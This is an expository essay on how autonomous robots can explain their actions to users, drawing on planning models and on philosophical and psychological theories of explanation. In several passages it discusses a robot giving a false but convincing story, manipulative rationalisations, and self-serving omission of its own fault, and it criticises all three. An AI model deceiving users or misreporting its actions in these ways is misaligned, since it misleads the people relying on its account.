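# Explaining an autonomous robot's actions: what counts as an explanation, and how much detail each user needs

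## What a user wants to know when a robot surprises them

An autonomous robot is a machine that chooses its own actions to reach a goal a person has set. Explainable robotics studies how these robots can tell people what they are doing and why. The field draws on AI planning, psychology and the philosophy of explanation. Its forerunner was the expert systems of early AI, which were rule-based programs that offered users explanations. Robots make the problem harder because they act step by step, in a room where somebody may be watching. That audience is still small in homes, where startups have only begun to test humanoid robots, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, and experts expect wider adoption to take years.

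Sakai and Nagai (2021) open their survey, *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, with a user who asks a robot for a cold carbonated drink. The robot heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The user might ask what the robot is doing, and it can reply that it is fetching a carbonated drink from the pantry. Drinks in a pantry are warm, so the user may then ask how the robot will serve the drink cold, and the robot can answer that it will pour it into a cup and add ice. A user who is sure there is a cold drink in the refrigerator may instead ask why the robot is going to the pantry, and the robot can answer that the user's younger brother drank the cold one that morning.

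A user who asks "what" wants to know the aim of a movement they can see. A user who asks "how" wants to know the remaining steps, and one who asks "why" wants to know why the robot chose these steps over the ones they expected. Sakai and Nagai point out that people seldom need to ask each other "what" because they share a body type, background knowledge and a context. A robot shares much less of this with its user, so even its aim can be unclear.

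The division into "what", "how" and "why" questions comes from Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation. Miller sorts the questions by the reasoning needed to answer them. To answer "what", the explainer only has to infer unobserved events from observed ones. To answer "how", the explainer has to work out which changes to the situation would have prevented the event. "Why" is the most demanding, because the explainer has to imagine that something had not happened and simulate what would have followed. For example, would the robot have gone to the refrigerator if the brother had left the can alone? *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) documents other questions that real users ask, including whether the robot needs help, but "what", "how" and "why" are enough for the pantry example.

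### How the robot came to choose the pantry

To see why a single "why" can have several good answers, it helps to know how a robot picks its actions. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, use a standard description from automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions. The robot's model, M_R, has five parts:

M_R = ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩

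F is the set of facts that can be true or false, such as "there is a can in the refrigerator". A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. I is the state in which the robot starts, and G is the goal, the set of facts that must be true at the end. A is the set of actions, and C gives each action a cost. Each action has preconditions (facts that must be true before the robot can perform it) and effects (facts that it makes true or false). After the robot performs action a in state s, the next state is s, minus the facts that a makes false, plus the facts that a makes true.

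A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if it ends in a state where the goal holds, and optimal if no valid plan costs less.

Suppose, for illustration, that the robot chooses the valid plan with the fewest steps. The refrigerator plan has three (go to the refrigerator, take the can, carry it to the user). The pantry plan has five (go to the pantry, take a can, go to the freezer, pour the drink over ice, carry it to the user). If M_R contains a can in the refrigerator, the robot chooses the refrigerator plan. Once the brother has drunk that can, the second step of that plan lacks a precondition, so the plan is no longer valid and the robot chooses the pantry plan. A single fact in I changed the decision, but the user can't tell which fact by watching the robot move.

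Many robots work from a policy. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) defines a policy as a rule that gives an action for every state, whereas a plan gives only one sequence of actions from start to goal. If the robot drops the can halfway, a policy still gives the next action. Sakai and Nagai use the two words interchangeably because they assume the robot also has a model of its environment, so it can work out the plan by simulating the policy.

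Much depends on that assumption today. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces Google DeepMind's latest robot model as a vision-language-action model, a learned system that turns images and instructions into movements. This is closer to a policy than to a hand-written list of facts and preconditions. An engineer might search such a system for the item "can in refrigerator" and find nothing that a person could read. Sakai and Nagai saw a version of this difficulty in reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy from rewards. Showing users the policy tells them which action goes with which state, but the only reason available for an action is that it should maximise total reward.

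### What the user expected

The user also has a model, M_U, which consists of their beliefs about the robot and its surroundings. They use it to predict the robot's behaviour. M_U is different from the user's beliefs about their own abilities. For example, someone who can reach the top shelf may know that the robot can't. Sreedharan and colleagues call M_U a model of expectation, and add that the robot may be unable to carry out the plans that seem sensible under this model.

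In the pantry scene, M_U could match M_R except that it still has a can in the refrigerator. In M_U the three-step plan works and the five-step plan is a pointless detour, so the user is surprised. This can happen without anyone reasoning incorrectly. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a toddler who makes an optimal chess move. An onlooker would still want to know how the toddler came up with it.

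M_U can differ from M_R in other places. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, sorted the possible mismatches for a robot arm on a wheelchair, which helps people with severe motor impairments to handle things around the house. A mismatch can concern objects or actions, and it can concern the robot's general knowledge or the scene in front of it. Transferred to the kitchen, this gives four ways for a user to be wrong about the robot:

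| | In general | In this scene |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | The user thinks the robot can recognise drink cans, and it has no such category. | The user thinks the robot has detected the can on the shelf, and it has not. |
| Actions | The user thinks the robot can pour drinks, and nobody has trained it to. | The user thinks the robot can pour now, and it has yet to pick up the can. |

Besch and colleagues also consider cases where the robot is wrong. Their robot may refuse to open a drawer because its model, M_R, lists the drawer as already open. Once the robot gives that reason, the user can reply that the drawer is shut, and the robot can correct M_R. The explanation is useful even though the robot's belief is false, because it shows the user what to correct.

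### One "why", several answers

Sakai and Nagai's second answer to the "why" question about the pantry is that the user can then have a cold drink when heading out later. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they class this as an answer to "what for?" and the reply about the brother as an answer to "how come?". The two answers seem to fit different situations, though. In the one about the brother, the refrigerator holds no drink, while in the other the robot is presumably leaving a cold can there for later.

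Users with different beliefs need different explanations of the same action, and a true explanation that helps one user can be nearly useless to another. Suppose the refrigerator is empty, the pantry has warm cans and the freezer has ice. A user who believes there is a can in the refrigerator needs to hear that the brother drank it. A user who watched him drink it doesn't need to be told, but if they wonder how a warm can could meet the request, they need to hear about the ice. A third user may suspect that the robot misheard and has gone for crackers. They only need to hear that it is fetching the drink, even though they asked a "why" question.

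A user can also have every fact right and still be confused by what the robot does. Chakraborti and colleagues note that a confused user may have a different model from the robot's, or may have the same model but lack the computing power to work out what follows from it. Five steps in a kitchen are easy to follow, but a user faced with a delivery schedule of hundreds of steps may need help with the inference, even when M_U needs no correction.

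Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, tie the three questions to the parts of a planner. The goal answers "what", the plan answers "how", and current knowledge about the context answers "why". This fits the example of the brother, who changed a fact in the context. It fits the example of the saved can less well, because there the user doesn't know about one of the robot's goals, which is to have a cold drink for the trip. The answer to a "why" question can be in any part of M_R that differs from the user's version.

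*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) provides some evidence on what people find useful in an explanation. Its 33 participants, students and academic staff, responded to descriptions of kitchen scenes. In one scene, a user tells a robot to load the cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is standing nearer to the table, but it opens the dishwasher first because it cannot open the door with its hands full. Participants said how surprised they were and whether they wanted an explanation, then rated six explanations for usefulness from 1 to 5. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. Explanations that gave the key circumstances behind the action averaged 4.38, compared with 1.53 for those that gave only the action and 1.59 for those that gave only the overall goal.

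The low scores make sense in terms of M_U. The user could already see the action and had set the goal, so neither statement changed their beliefs. Longer accounts of the robot's beliefs (3.88) or its intentions (3.34) also scored lower than the key circumstances alone. The study is small, and its participants read about a robot in a still picture rather than having one in their kitchen, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But these limitations probably don't explain the gap between about 1.5 and 4.4.

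### The person in the kitchen and the engineer

Much work on explainable AI is aimed at engineers rather than users. It concerns classifiers, systems that make a single decision such as labelling an image, and it usually shows which inputs most affected the decision, by highlighting pixels or ranking features. Sakai and Nagai illustrate the difference with a diagnosis of influenza. If the system bases its diagnosis on joint pain, people accept the explanation because it fits what they already believe about influenza. If it cites a scraped knee, they are not convinced, even if the knee really was an important factor in the computation. The scraped knee would be very useful to an engineer because it points to a fault, but a patient would simply stop trusting the diagnosis.

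Sreedharan and colleagues observe that engineers debugging a system are also willing to learn its internal terms, which makes it less important for explanations to be easy to understand. A user waiting for a drink doesn't have that patience. The user also needs a different kind of thing explained, because the robot's trip to the pantry is one step in a sequence and makes sense only in light of the steps still to come.

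Explanations of classifiers are useful for more than debugging, so Sakai and Nagai overstate the contrast when they limit them to that purpose. Someone refused a bank loan can use the information that the system based its decision on a lack of collateral. Sreedharan and colleagues use such a case to test whether the explanation is sound: if the applicant then provides collateral, the decision should change. It is safer to say that the explanation depends on who needs it and for what. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) presents a draft standard for transparency based on this principle. The standard specifies time-stamped logs of sensor readings, commands and movements for accident investigators. For end users, one level is a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and the next is one that answers "what would you do if…?". A user can use the second function to improve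 M_U before any surprise occurs, for instance by asking a care robot what it would do if they fell.

### What the robot needs before it can answer

Sakai and Nagai reduce the problem to four requirements. The robot needs a decision process that people can interpret. It needs an estimate of the user's model, est(M_U), because it cannot access M_U directly. It must select the information the user is missing. It must then present that information in words, images or another form the user can understand.

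The second requirement is easy to overlook because people meet it without effort. Sakai and Nagai describe a toddler whose parents have always opened the front door. Telling the child to open it doesn't help. An adult guesses what the child doesn't know and explains the key, the keyhole and the turn to the left. Reciting the whole plan doesn't meet the third requirement, because the five steps to the pantry and back don't include the brother. The alternative is to find the change to the user's model that makes the plan sensible, which researchers call model reconciliation.

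Sakai and Nagai sorted 25 existing methods by the requirements they addressed. Eight dealt with selection, seven with presentation, six with an interpretable decision process and only four with estimating the user's model. No method covered more than two of these four requirements. They added that no model yet performed well at estimating what a person thinks. As of 2021, researchers had made more progress on picking out important moments in a robot's behaviour than on working out which users those moments mattered to.

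The requirements also suggest an order of work, with some steps added at the start and end. Before the robot can select what to say, its designers have to decide what would count as an explanation, and the robot has to identify the question and judge whether it needs a reply. The answer must then come from the process that sent the robot to the pantry, because a plausible story about a brother is easy to generate and may be false. Next the robot compares M_R with est(M_U) to find what the user lacks, and chooses how much of it to tell and in what detail. Afterwards it needs some way to check that the user understood.

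Sakai and Nagai claim that a complete account of every action would far exceed what a person can absorb, so the robot has to choose a level of detail. In their view, the right level depends on what the user already knows and on the trust between user and robot. They state this as a premise and report no experiment to support it.

The part about information follows from the planning picture, because facts already in M_U add nothing to an explanation. The part about trust is less straightforward, because trust seems to affect both whether users ask for an explanation and whether they believe it. Sreedharan and colleagues note that people ask for fewer explanations from those they trust, even when the behaviour puzzles them. Sakai and Nagai add that people give up a firm belief only if they fully trust the explainer. So a user who has lived happily with the robot for a year may watch it go to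 the pantry and ask nothing, or accept one sentence about the brother. A new user who is certain that there is a can in the refrigerator may disbelieve the same sentence and go to check.

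## Deciding whether an answer is an explanation

The user watches the robot head for the pantry and asks why. The robot could reply that the younger brother drank the cold can that morning. It could also recite its plan, say that the trip maximised its expected reward, or hand over a full log of its sensor readings. Or it could falsely claim that the refrigerator has broken down, which the user would readily believe. A designer who wants the robot to choose well needs a way to tell which of these replies are explanations. Philosophers have proposed several tests, mostly with scientific explanations in mind.

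### Deriving the action from laws

Much of the later debate is a reaction to Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. On their account an explanation is an argument whose conclusion describes the event:

conditions C₁, …, Cₖ + general laws L₁, …, Lᵣ ⟹ event E

One of Hempel and Oppenheim's examples is a thermometer in hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it rises, because the glass heats up and expands first, which makes more room inside. Then the mercury warms and expands by more than the glass did. The premises of this explanation are a set of conditions and a set of laws. The conditions are that the tube is made of glass, holds mercury and is in hot water. The laws describe how the two materials expand and how heat travels through them. Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for an explanation. The description of the event must follow logically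 from the premises, and the premises must include general laws that the derivation needs, be testable and be true.

A robot that plans fits this pattern unusually well. The conditions are its goal and the facts in I. The laws are the preconditions, effects and costs of its actions, plus the rule that it carries out the lowest-cost valid plan. Together they entail that the robot goes to the pantry. Hempel and Oppenheim also say that explanation and prediction have the same form, so an explanation is fully adequate only if someone who had the premises in time could have predicted the event. A user who knew about the brother and was right about the rest of M_R could have predicted the trip.

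The standard counterexample is a flagpole and its shadow. Given the angle of the sun, anyone can calculate the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the pole's height from the shadow's length. Both derivations meet the four requirements, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. The kitchen example has the same problem. The robot would have gone to the refrigerator if there had been a can in it, so the user can deduce from the trip to the pantry that the refrigerator has no can, but the trip doesn't explain why. Defenders of the four requirements can reply that the premises must also state causes, but that concedes a good deal to accounts that start from causation.

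Another objection, which Kitcher attributes to Michael Scriven, is that the requirements rule out too much, because people accept historical narratives as explanations even when nobody can state the laws behind them. "Your brother drank it this morning" is a very short narrative of this kind. Hempel and Oppenheim allow speakers to leave out obvious premises, as when someone says that a lump of sugar disappeared because it was in hot tea. The robot in the kitchen can do the same, because M_U already contains every premise except the one about the can. Once the robot supplies that premise, the user can finish the derivation alone.

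### Information about causes

In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis argues that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, which contains everything the event depended on, directly or through other events. For a car crash, this includes the icy road, the bald tyre and the drunk driver, but also the birth of the driver's grandmother. For the trip to the pantry, it includes the brother's drink, the user's request, the last supermarket delivery and the job interview of the engineer who wrote the planner. On Lewis's account, the shadow does not explain the flagpole's height because it is not one of the causes of that height.

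The hard cases for this account are explanations that seem to name no cause. A collapsing star stops collapsing because physics allows no denser state for it to enter, so nothing had to hold it back. Lewis replies that this explanation gives negative information about causes, namely that the stopping had none beyond those of the collapse itself. Similarly, a user in the kitchen might ask why the robot didn't bring a cold drink in two steps, and the robot could answer that no two-step plan exists. This case is easier because the robot's planner searched for a shorter plan and found none, and that search is among the causes of what the robot did.

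A more practical worry is that almost any truth about the past qualifies, grandmother included. Lewis accepts this. In his view people have more or less explanation, and there is no standard portion that an answer must complete. What others put into a definition, he puts into a list of seven ways to explain badly. The kitchen offers an example of each:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| The information is false. | "The pantry is closer", when it is farther away. |
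| It is true but rules out very little. | "Something in the kitchen has changed." |
| The explainer had no good reason to believe it. | The robot blames the brother on a guess and happens to be right. |
| It is stale news. | The user watched the brother drink the can. |
| It is about the wrong part of the history. | "You asked me for a drink." |
| The listener can't take it in, or doesn't believe it. | The brother comes up in the fortieth sentence. |
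| It leaves the listener's own mistake in place. | "There are cans in the pantry", to a user who still thinks there is one in the refrigerator. |

According to Lewis, these seven faults are not specific to explanation. Someone describing Melbourne's rail and tram network could go wrong in the same ways. The last fault is perhaps the easiest for a robot to commit, because the sentence about the pantry is true, clear and possibly new to the user.

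### The alternative the user has in mind

That sentence fails because the user was comparing the pantry with the refrigerator. Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, makes such comparisons part of what a why-question is. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than hand it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers only the question about handing it back. Van Fraassen therefore gives a why-question three parts:

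Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the topic, the event being asked about. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes P. R is the relevance relation, which fixes the kind of factor the questioner is asking for. An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Whoever gives it claims that P is true, that the other members of X are false, that A is true, and that A is relevant in the sense of R. In the kitchen example, P is the trip to the pantry, the only other member of X is a trip to the refrigerator, and A is the fact that the refrigerator has no can.

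Van Fraassen illustrates R with a father who asks why the porch light is on. His son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. This reply is impudent if the father wants to know whether they are expecting company, but it is a good answer if they are rewiring the house and he fears a short circuit. A robot that cites the voltage in its motors may likewise fail to tell the user what they want to know. Choosing between reasons and mechanical causes needs its own rules.

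The scheme also shows when a robot should correct a question instead of answering it. A user who suspects that the robot has gone for crackers may ask why it is going to the pantry rather than getting the drink. The robot is doing both, so the question wrongly assumes that it isn't getting the drink, and therefore doesn't arise. The robot should reply, "I am getting your drink."

Van Fraassen judges an answer A by how probable it is, how far it favours P, the fact to be explained, over its rivals, and whether another answer would do better. An answer can favour P while making it slightly less probable. In one of his examples, ten outcomes each start with a probability of 0.099. The answer lowers one of them to 0.090 and leaves every other alternative at about 0.001. It favours that outcome because the outcome is now far more probable than the rest.

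Wesley Salmon and Philip Kitcher objected that with no limits on R, anything can explain anything. For example, if R is the influence of the stars, a true description of the planets' positions counts as an answer to why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that van Fraassen had already excluded such answers. He wrote that a factor must be scientifically relevant before context can select it, and astrology is not an accepted science. Salmon and Kitcher also argued that if van Fraassen adds such limits, he must admit that theories have an objective merit beyond fitting the observations, which he denies. This second objection matters much less to a robot's designer than to philosophers of science, because the designer can define R by what the robot's decision actually depended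 on.

Peter Lipton argued that whether a cause explains an event depends on the alternative the event is compared with. In his example of a race at high altitude, the altitude may explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, if only Johnson does well in thin air. It won't explain why Johnson won rather than Williams, if Williams also does well in thin air. In the kitchen, the missing can explains why the robot chose the pantry rather than the refrigerator. It doesn't explain why the robot chose the pantry rather than the corner shop, because the can would also have had to be missing from the refrigerator for the robot to go to the shop.

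Lewis had proposed a simpler rule, that an explanation should cite causes of the event that would not have been causes of the alternative. For example, he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford because Monash University invited him. His love of good philosophy and plenty of trains would have been a cause of either visit, so it doesn't explain the choice. Lipton thought this rule too weak. In a variation on the kitchen example, the pantry and the refrigerator both hold cans, and the robot still goes to the pantry. The cans in the pantry pass Lewis's test, because they are a cause of that trip and would not have been a cause of a trip to the refrigerator. But they don't explain the choice, because the refrigerator had a can too. Lipton's difference condition requires a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. The original example meets this condition, because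 there are cans in the pantry and none in the refrigerator.

If a robot picks one of two identical cans at random, it can't answer "why this can rather than that one?" because there is no difference to cite. Lewis accepts this for all chance events, but adds that the plain question still has an answer, such as that the robot took a can because the user wanted a drink. A robot that chose at random should say so. *Explanation's Many Contrasts*, however, suggests that even a plain question like ["Why did Adam eat the apple?"] can take a contrastive form.

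The user may also compare two things that both happened. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes "why P rather than Q?", where Q is hypothetical, from "why P but Q?", where Q is another fact. "Why the pantry today but the refrigerator yesterday?" is a question of the second kind, and its answer is a difference between the two mornings.

### Explaining to somebody

Unlike the criteria so far, the philosopher Peter Achinstein's account treats explaining as an act aimed at a listener's understanding. A speaker explains an event by saying something to make the event understandable to someone, while believing that it is a correct answer and intending the listener to understand the event by coming to know that the answer is correct. Saying "Your brother drank it this morning" can be such an act, but the same words could also be a complaint about the brother. The story about the broken refrigerator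 isn't an attempt to explain, because the robot doesn't believe it.

One objection to Achinstein's account is that explanations can exist without anyone performing an act of explaining. Lewis points out that a theory may explain things nobody has noticed it implies. He also questions the requirement that explanations produce understanding. If understanding means seeing the causes as simple or familiar, a good explanation shouldn't produce it when the causes are neither. If it means possessing explanatory information, the requirement is redundant. But the requirement matters to a robot's designer, because a robot can display information on a user's tablet without any of it entering M_U.

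Designers can mostly avoid the harder question of whether a robot can intend or believe anything. They can check whether the reply matches M_R, and whether the robot selected it because est(M_U) indicated that the user lacked that information.

The psychologist Denis Hilton argued in 1990 that explanation is a form of conversation. The explainer works out the causes and then tells another person about them, following the rules of ordinary talk. Hilton took these rules from the philosopher Paul Grice, whose maxims are to say only what you believe and have evidence for, to give as much information as the conversation needs and no more, to be relevant, and to be clear. Most of Lewis's seven faults break one of these maxims. For instance, a guess about the brother breaks the maxim about evidence, and stale news breaks the one about quantity.

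Hilton's view doesn't replace the others, because communicating a factor well doesn't make it a cause. A robot's designer still has to consider the listener, since the purpose of explaining is to get the listener to understand the answer. Some philosophers instead conclude that conversation is a side issue. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) quotes a comparison with astronomers, who study the distortion of the atmosphere only to see the stars more clearly. It also describes philosophers as more reluctant to learn from psychologists than psychologists are to learn from them.

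Miller's 2019 review brought this research together for AI. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, so explanations are contrastive. They are selected, because people pick a few causes out of many, and their biases affect which ones. They are social, because the explainer adapts them to what the listener seems to need. Miller also found that statistics seldom make effective explanations. Telling the user that 94% of the robot's drink errands end at the pantry would leave them asking why this one did.

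### Three true replies that leave the user puzzled

The recited plan is the most tempting of the robot's other replies, because the robot already has it. Write plan(M) for the plan that someone reasoning from model M would choose. Then plan(M_R) is the pantry plan and plan(M_U) is the refrigerator plan. When the robot lists its five steps, the user learns what it will do, but M_U still contains a can in the refrigerator, so plan(M_U) hasn't changed. The user now knows every detail of what still looks like a detour. Sakai and Nagai define an explanation, ε, by what it does to the user's model as the robot estimates it:

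plan(est(M_U) + ε) = plan(M_R)

They stress that ε is not the plan itself. The plan fails Hempel and Oppenheim's requirements too. Its first step is the event that needs explaining, so the event follows from the premises without a law.

Reciting the plan can still help in two ways. A user who trusts the robot may infer from the plan that someone must have taken the can, but then the user has supplied the explanation. A later step in the plan can also explain an earlier one. If the user asks why the robot is opening the freezer, "to get ice for your drink" is a good answer.

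A robot's answer "It maximised my expected reward" resembles a doctor's reply, discussed by Lewis, that opium puts patients to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Philosophers usually cite this as an empty explanation, but Lewis finds a little information in it, because it rules out the possibility that opium is inert and that merchants sneak a real sleeping drug to anyone who takes it. Likewise, the robot's reply rules out that a neighbour is steering it by remote control. But the robot could have given the same reply if it had gone to the refrigerator instead, so the reply doesn't explain why it chose one action over the other.

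The answer becomes more useful when the robot breaks down the expected reward by source, a method Sakai and Nagai mention in their survey. The robot might report that choosing the refrigerator scores better on distance but brings no reward for delivering a drink. This is a difference between the fact and the foil, although the user may still wonder what happened to the can.

The full sensor log has the opposite defect. It records the moment when the robot's camera found no can, but the user would have to find that moment among thousands of readings. Lewis would say that the log holds plenty of explanatory information, but more than the user can handle. An accident investigator with the right software might get an excellent explanation from the same file.

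### A false reply that satisfies the user

The story about the broken refrigerator has none of these defects. It is short, it addresses the foil, and it makes sense of the trip to the pantry for a user who believes it. It even satisfies Sakai and Nagai's formula, which does not require ε to be true. They describe explanation as bridging a gap between two parties, and suggest that a visible effort to bridge it may build trust even when the logical gap remains. If an explanation only has to close the gap, a convincing falsehood qualifies.

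Judging explanations by their effect has some merit. A robot explains itself so that people can predict it and work with it, and a designer can measure whether they do. Strict truth also seems too much to ask of a short answer. "The refrigerator is empty" is false if there is milk in it, but nobody would mind. Lewis himself insists that our ancestors had explanatory knowledge even though they seldom got the laws of nature quite right, and that a false statement can be closer to or farther from the truth.

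But blaming a broken refrigerator does harm that the explanation about the overlooked milk doesn't. The user may throw out the food or call a repairer. After the next delivery the robot will go to the refrigerator, and the user will be surprised again, with a worse model than before. A falsehood can close one gap in the user's understanding only by opening others, which counts against it even if only effects matter. Lewis goes further, arguing that if someone hopes to hear that the CIA was behind an event and it wasn't, telling them it was has no merit at all, not even merit outweighed by the falsehood. Telling them that the CIA wasn't involved does have merit, because it addresses the question they care about.

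Requiring only that an explanation be true is also awkward, because the sensor log then seems to qualify. Hempel would have accepted that, since he wanted a concept of explanation that doesn't depend on the listener, just as a mathematical proof is a proof whether or not the reader can follow it. Lewis's distinction between two senses of "explanation" removes most of the difficulty. The word can mean a body of information or an act of conveying it. The log contains an explanation in the first sense, but handing it over is a poor act of explaining. The story about the broken refrigerator isn't an explanation even in the first sense, because it contains no correct information about why the robot moved. A designer can turn the log into a good answer by selecting from it, but has to discard the false story.

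*Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) argues for a strict standard of accuracy in robots' explanations. It rejects rationalisations, meaning plausible accounts constructed afterwards without regard to how the system reached its decision. An explanation should be accurate about causes (what in the robot and its surroundings led to the action), purposes (which task the action served) and norms (which social or moral rules the robot took into account). For example, a robot with a low battery may stay still because a child is blocking its charging station. Unless the robot mentions the child, people will see only that it failed to recharge.

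Norms are where a false answer is most tempting. "I'm sorry if I've hurt you, I'm just trying to help" sounds considerate, but Arnold and colleagues call it crass and manipulative if nothing in the robot's design connects its behaviour to helping. Their remedy is to write the norms into the robot's objectives, so that it can cite the rules it really follows. In their example, a robot in a shop has enough money for a pair of glasses or a watch, but not both. It has two objectives:

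for every item x: F(holding x and outside the shop)

for every item x: G not(holding x, not having bought x, and outside the shop)

F means "now or at some later time" and G means "now and always", so the robot should leave with as many items as it can and should never shoplift. The rule against shoplifting has higher priority, so no number of extra items can justify breaking it. If the owner asks why the robot left the watch behind, it can cite the rule and the lack of money, both of which determined what it did.

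Arnold and colleagues also describe two incidents. Near Los Angeles, a bystander pressed the buttons on a patrol robot to call the police to a fight, but the robot carried on with its rounds. In Pittsburgh, a delivery robot waiting for a crossing light blocked the dropped kerb and left a student in a wheelchair stuck in the street. In both cases people lacked an explanation, so neither shows what a false one would have done. Their stronger argument for accuracy is that people act on what a robot tells them about itself. They may stand nearer to it or give it a harder task, and a comforting story gives them no reliable basis for either decision. However, a learned system with no readable objectives may be unable to meet this standard. Arnold and colleagues accept this, and say that explanation matters less where people only need to predict a robot.

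A statement can accurately reflect M_R and still be false. Suppose the robot's camera missed a cold can behind the milk. "There is no can in the refrigerator" is then false, and Hempel and Oppenheim would reject it as an explanation, even though it describes the part of M_R that sent the robot to the pantry. Similarly, the wheelchair-mounted arm failed to open a closed drawer because its model listed the drawer as open. "I didn't see a can in the refrigerator" is true whether or not a can is there, and it gives the user a reason to look behind the milk.

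### A test with three parts

Neither truth nor effect is enough alone, so a robot's reply should pass a test that includes both:

1. It is true. It correctly reports something on which the robot's decision depended.
2. It is relevant to the foil. If that fact had been different, the robot would have done what the user expected.
3. It is intelligible to this user. They can take it in and, together with what they already believe, see why the robot acted as it did.

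For a user who expected a trip to the refrigerator, the reply about the brother is true, relevant and intelligible. The reply about the broken refrigerator is false, the plan and the reward are irrelevant, and the log is unintelligible. A designer needs access to the decision process to check truth, the user's foil to check relevance, and a good est(M_U) to check intelligibility.

The relevance condition needs care when either of two facts would have been enough on its own. Suppose the refrigerator is empty and its door is jammed. The robot still would not have gone there if someone had only put a can back or only freed the door, so each fact fails the test alone, although together they explain the choice. The robot therefore has to consider changing both facts at once.

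A reply can also pass all three parts and still mislead. Suppose there were two cold cans that morning, and the brother drank one and the robot dropped the other. If either can had still been there, the robot would have gone to the refrigerator. "Your brother drank it" would then be true, relevant and easy to understand, but it would leave out that the robot dropped the other can. People also select causes in self-serving ways, and a robot that learns to explain from their example could end up doing the same.

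## Choosing between reasons and mechanical causes

When the user asks why the robot is going to the pantry, it could give a reason, as a person would, such as "I thought the refrigerator was empty." It could also give a mechanical cause, such as "The object detector returned no match for a drink can." Both answers can be true, because the detector's result may have removed the can from M_R. Users may draw different conclusions from the two answers, and researchers disagree about which kind informs users better.

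### Treating a robot as an agent with beliefs

Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. People taking the physical stance reason from its materials and the laws of nature. Those taking the design stance reason from the purpose its makers gave it, as they do with an alarm clock. Those taking the intentional stance treat it as a rational agent. They work out which beliefs and desires it should have in its situation, then predict that it will do what serves those desires if those beliefs are true. Dennett argued for taking the intentional stance toward machines such as chess computers because people can't predict the machine's next move from its purpose, and physics helps even less (Papagni and Koeszegi, 2022, *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots*).

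The user in the kitchen took the intentional stance before the robot moved. They assumed it wanted to bring a cold drink and knew about the can in the refrigerator, so they expected it to go there. This method suits a planning robot well because its goal G serves as a desire, the facts in its current state serve as beliefs, and choosing the optimal valid plan is a kind of rationality.

The intentional stance isn't useful for every machine. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, contrast the chess computer with a thermostat. We can say that the thermostat wants the room at 73 degrees and knows that it cooled overnight, but we can predict its behaviour just as well from a plain description of the device. Many studies had shown people taking the intentional stance towards robots, but hardly any had tested whether it helped them predict what robots do. Thellman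 and Ziemke propose testing this with the false-belief task, which psychologists use to study how children reason about other minds. In a kitchen version, the robot sees a can in the refrigerator and goes off to charge. Someone then drinks the can, and a participant predicts where the robot will go for a drink. A participant who answers "the refrigerator" has probably considered what the robot believes, because someone going only by the facts would say "the pantry".

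Datteri (2026) finds a gap in the questionnaires that most researchers use instead. Participants choose between mental and non-mental descriptions of a robot in a picture, but nobody asks them whether they think the robot is rational. Users can predict what a robot will do from what it knows only if they assume that it acts sensibly on that knowledge. A user who doesn't assume this could accept that the robot knows about the can and still expect it to wander into the hall.

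Dennett also drew the distinction between "how come?" and "what for?" that Sakai and Nagai applied to the pantry example. "Why does ice float?" is a "how come?" question, and its answer describes a process. "Why are you handing me your camera?" is a "what for?" question, and its answer gives a purpose. These two kinds of question do not correspond well to the robot's two replies. The robot went to the pantry to get a drink, which answers "what for?" Its belief about the refrigerator and the detector's result both explain how it came to look there, so a designer who knows that the user is asking "how come?" still has to choose between them.

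### How people explain actions and accidents

The psychologist Bertram Malle has studied how people make this choice when they explain human behaviour. In his theory, it depends on whether the behaviour was intentional. People explain unintended behaviour by its causes, for example that someone sneezed because of the pepper. They explain intended behaviour mainly by reasons, which are the beliefs and desires that led the agent to decide on it. As *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) summarises the theory, people assume that agents pursue what they want efficiently, given what they believe and value. Sometimes people instead explain an intended act by what gave the agent those reasons, or by what enabled the act. The kitchen offers an example of each kind:

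| What the explanation cites | Example |
|---|---|
| A desire | "I wanted to get you a drink." |
| A belief | "I thought the refrigerator was empty." |
| The causal history of a reason | "The object detector returned no match." |
| An enabling factor | "Somebody had left the pantry door open." |
| The cause of an unintended event | "The can was wet and slipped out of my gripper." |

On this reading, the detector's result doesn't compete with the belief, because it explains where the belief came from.

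Thellman and de Graaf note in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* that the theory also covers wording. An explanation can present the same belief as a reason with a mental verb ("I thought the refrigerator was empty") or without one ("the refrigerator was empty").

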